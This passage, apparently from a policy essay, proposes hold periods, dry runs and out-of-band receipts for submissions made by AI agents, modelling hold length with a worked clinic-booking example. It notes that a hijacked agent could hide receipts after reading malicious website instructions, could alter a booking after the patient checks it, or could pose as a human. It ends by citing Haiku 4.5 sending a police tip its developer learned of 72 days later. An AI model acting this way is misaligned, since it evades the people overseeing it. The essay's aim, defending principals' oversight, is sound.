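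Chan and colleagues also worry that developers and users will supervise agents less if somebody else pays for mistakes. They suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium or a share of each loss. That makes sense when a submission has already taken effect and is expensive to reverse. During a hold, the clinic has lost very little, and a premium would mainly exclude patients who can't afford it.

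### A hold for clinic bookings

A clinic could build a hold into its booking page in six steps:

1. **Dry run.** The agent sends the completed form marked as a trial. The clinic replies with what would happen, such as an appointment on Thursday 17 December at 3:20 p.m., and saves nothing.
2. **Submission.** The agent sends the form with an idempotency key. The clinic reserves the slot, marks the booking as pending and states when it will take effect.
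3. **Receipt.** The clinic texts the patient at the number in her records.
4. **Hold.** Until the stated time, the clinic's staff don't act on the booking.
5. **Cancel.** The patient can cancel by replying "no", without a charge or a reason.
6. **Commit.** If she hasn't cancelled, the booking takes effect at the stated time. After that, the clinic's usual cancellation terms apply.

Cloud computing services already let programmers preview a command's effects with a dry run. Patil and colleagues suggested that other services offer dry runs too, so that people can see the result of an agent's action before approving it. A careful agent could also use the preview to notice that it had picked the 10th instead of the 17th. But the clinic sends the preview to the agent, and a careless or hijacked agent may not show it to the patient.

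The receipt therefore has to reach her by a route the agent doesn't control. The clinic shouldn't use a phone number from the new form, because an agent that invented the booking may have invented the number too. If the form changes her phone number, the clinic should send the receipt to the old one. A new patient has no number on file. The clinic could call her before committing the booking, but this takes staff time and still relies on the number from the form.

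Many people will let their agents read their texts. An agent that can also delete or answer texts could hide the receipt, either mistakenly while tidying the inbox or because a website contained malicious instructions. A phone call, or an app that asks for a fingerprint, is harder for the agent to intercept. A letter would be enough for slow matters such as benefit claims. A blind patient whose agent reads all her messages aloud should be able to choose a phone call.

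If the agent edits the form during the hold, the clinic should send a new receipt and restart the hold. Otherwise an agent could submit the right date, wait until the patient had read the text, and change the date a minute before the commit. The database must also ensure that a pending booking is either cancelled or committed, never both. Without that rule, a patient who replies at the last second could receive a cancellation notice for an appointment that still exists.

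### Submissions that can't wait

An office can often record a submission on arrival and delay only its effect. If a comment on a proposed rule arrives ten minutes before the deadline, it is on time even if the agency holds it until the next evening. The visa form already works much like this, since nothing happens until the applicant takes another step.

Kang and colleagues sort actions by whether an agent can reverse them exactly, reverse them while some condition lasts, compensate for them at a loss, or do nothing. An office could use similar categories, but it also has to ask what waiting would cost:

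| Submission | Undoing it later | Cost of waiting | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a regulator | Partly possible, but the company may have read it | Low | Hold for a day |
| New bank account for benefit payments | Hard once the money has gone | Low unless a payment is due | Hold, with a receipt to the old contact details |
| Specialist appointment next month | Easy at first, harder near the date | Blocks the slot for others | Hold for a few hours |
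| Share order | Only by trading again at a new price | High | No hold, but limits on price and size |
| Report of a gas leak | Impossible once a crew has set out | Possibly fatal | No hold; call the sender back while the crew travels |

A hold is most useful when a submission is hard to undo and can safely wait, such as a change of bank account. It is a poor fit for a gas leak report, because a six-hour delay could kill somebody, while a false alarm wastes an hour of an engineer's time.

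### How long to wait

A longer hold gives the principal more time to notice a mistake, but it delays every correct submission too. Let *p* be the chance that a submission is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong one takes effect. Suppose the principal notices mistakes at a constant rate *r* per hour, so that the chance she has still not noticed after *T* hours is exp(−*rT*). If each hour of delay costs *c*, the expected cost of a submission is

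*pL* · exp(−*rT*) + *cT*

The first term falls as the hold gets longer, and the second rises. The total is lowest when one more hour would cost as much as it saves, so that *rpL* · exp(−*rT*) = *c*. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = ln(*rpL*/*c*) / *r*

If *rpL* is no greater than *c*, even the first minute of delay costs at least as much as it saves, so it is best not to hold the submission.

Suppose 1% of bookings for expensive treatment are wrong, a wrong one costs $2,000, the patient takes two hours on average to notice (*r* = 0.5), and each hour of delay costs $0.50. Then *rpL* is $10 an hour, and *T* is ln(20)/0.5, or about 6 hours. A hold of that length reduces the expected cost per booking from $20 to about $4, of which $3 is from waiting and $1 is from mistakes the patient doesn't notice in time.

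With the same figures, a hold isn't worthwhile if a mistake costs less than $100. A mistake in booking a routine check-up would usually cost less than that, so a receipt with easy cancellation would be enough.

The result depends heavily on how quickly patients notice:

| Average time to notice | Best hold | Expected cost per booking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.2 hours | $1.35 |
| 2 hours | 6.0 hours | $4.00 |
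| 20 hours | 13.9 hours | $16.93 |
| 50 hours | None | $20.00 |

If patients take 20 hours to notice, even the best hold saves only about $3. The clinic would do better to improve its message, for instance by putting the date in the first line, than to make patients wait longer.

The constant rate is a simplification, because agents can submit bookings while patients are asleep. A six-hour hold that starts at midnight ends before most patients have looked at their phones. The clinic could count only waking hours toward the hold, or wait until at least noon to commit overnight bookings.

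The clinic might also hold only agent-made bookings, if people make fewer mistakes. With a human error rate of 0.1%, the best hold in this example drops to about 1.4 hours. But an agent posing as a person would then get its bookings confirmed sooner, which would give operators another reason to hide their agents. A clinic that can't reliably recognise agents should use the same hold for everybody.

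### Agents that reserve and release

People can also hoard slots if holds are free. The reseller can reserve every Thursday slot for six hours, advertise them, confirm the ones he sells and let the rest lapse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* leaves open how people might abuse rollbacks, and hoarding is one of the easiest ways.

Honest agents could cause the same shortage. Mraz and colleagues expect agents to send many requests in parallel and later abort, retry or compensate for many of them. Suppose five clinics each have 20 new patients a day, and every patient's agent reserves a slot at all five while comparing the clinics. Each clinic then receives 100 reservations a day. If each reservation lasts six hours, 25 of the clinic's slots are blocked on average. If each agent reserved a slot at only one clinic, an average of 5 would be blocked.

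A clinic can limit each patient to one open reservation, which stops a reseller who can't supply a different patient for every slot. However, the clinic can't see slots a patient has reserved elsewhere. A deposit would make every reservation cost money, but it would burden patients who can't easily afford it.

The clinic can also shorten the hold when slots are scarce. If keeping a slot from other patients raises the cost of delay from $0.50 to $2 an hour, the best hold in the example falls from six hours to about three. The clinic could also give less time to phone numbers whose reservations have repeatedly lapsed.

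The reseller may try to reserve a slot again the second it lapses. To prevent this, the clinic could bar a patient from reserving the same slot twice and put lapsed slots back on the calendar at random times. A waiting list would be fairer, because the next patient gets the slot even if her software is slow.

### When nobody looks

A hold helps only if someone reads the receipt. If 40% of patients in the $2,000 example never look at it, the best hold is about 5 hours and the expected cost rises from $4 to about $11.50. Mistakes affecting the patients who never look account for $8 of that, and a longer hold would not reduce it.

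More messages could make this worse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that people may ignore an agent's alerts if they are too frequent or too complicated. If the patient's agent sends thirty forms a week and each one triggers a text, she will probably stop reading the texts, including the one about the wrong Thursday. Receipts for minor submissions could go into a weekly summary, with texts reserved for submissions that are expensive or hard to undo.

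The clinic could also let the booking lapse unless the patient confirms it, rather than commit it unless she cancels. This protects a patient whose agent booked something she never asked for, but a patient who wanted the appointment and missed the text would lose it.

If the patient doesn't respond, the better default is the one with the lower average loss. Committing the booking costs *pL* on average, which is $20 in the example. Letting it lapse costs (1 − *p*)*V*, where *V* is the loss from dropping a booking she wanted, so lapsing is cheaper if *V* is below about $20. The threshold is probably higher in practice, because people who asked for a booking are more likely to answer, which leaves a larger share of mistakes among the unanswered ones. A clinic with plenty of free slots could let bookings lapse, since a patient who missed the text can book again. But if the next opening is in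 March, losing the slot could cost her far more than $20.

The receiving system could also send a copy of the receipt to the agent's operator when the agent signs its request. The operator's software could then compare every receipt with the instruction the agent received. This would give the operator more access to private information, so the copy should contain only what the agent submitted. Anthropic could have learned of Haiku 4.5's tip that night instead of 72 days later if Haiku 4.5 had signed the tip, the police website had sent Anthropic a receipt, and Anthropic had set up a way to read such receipts.
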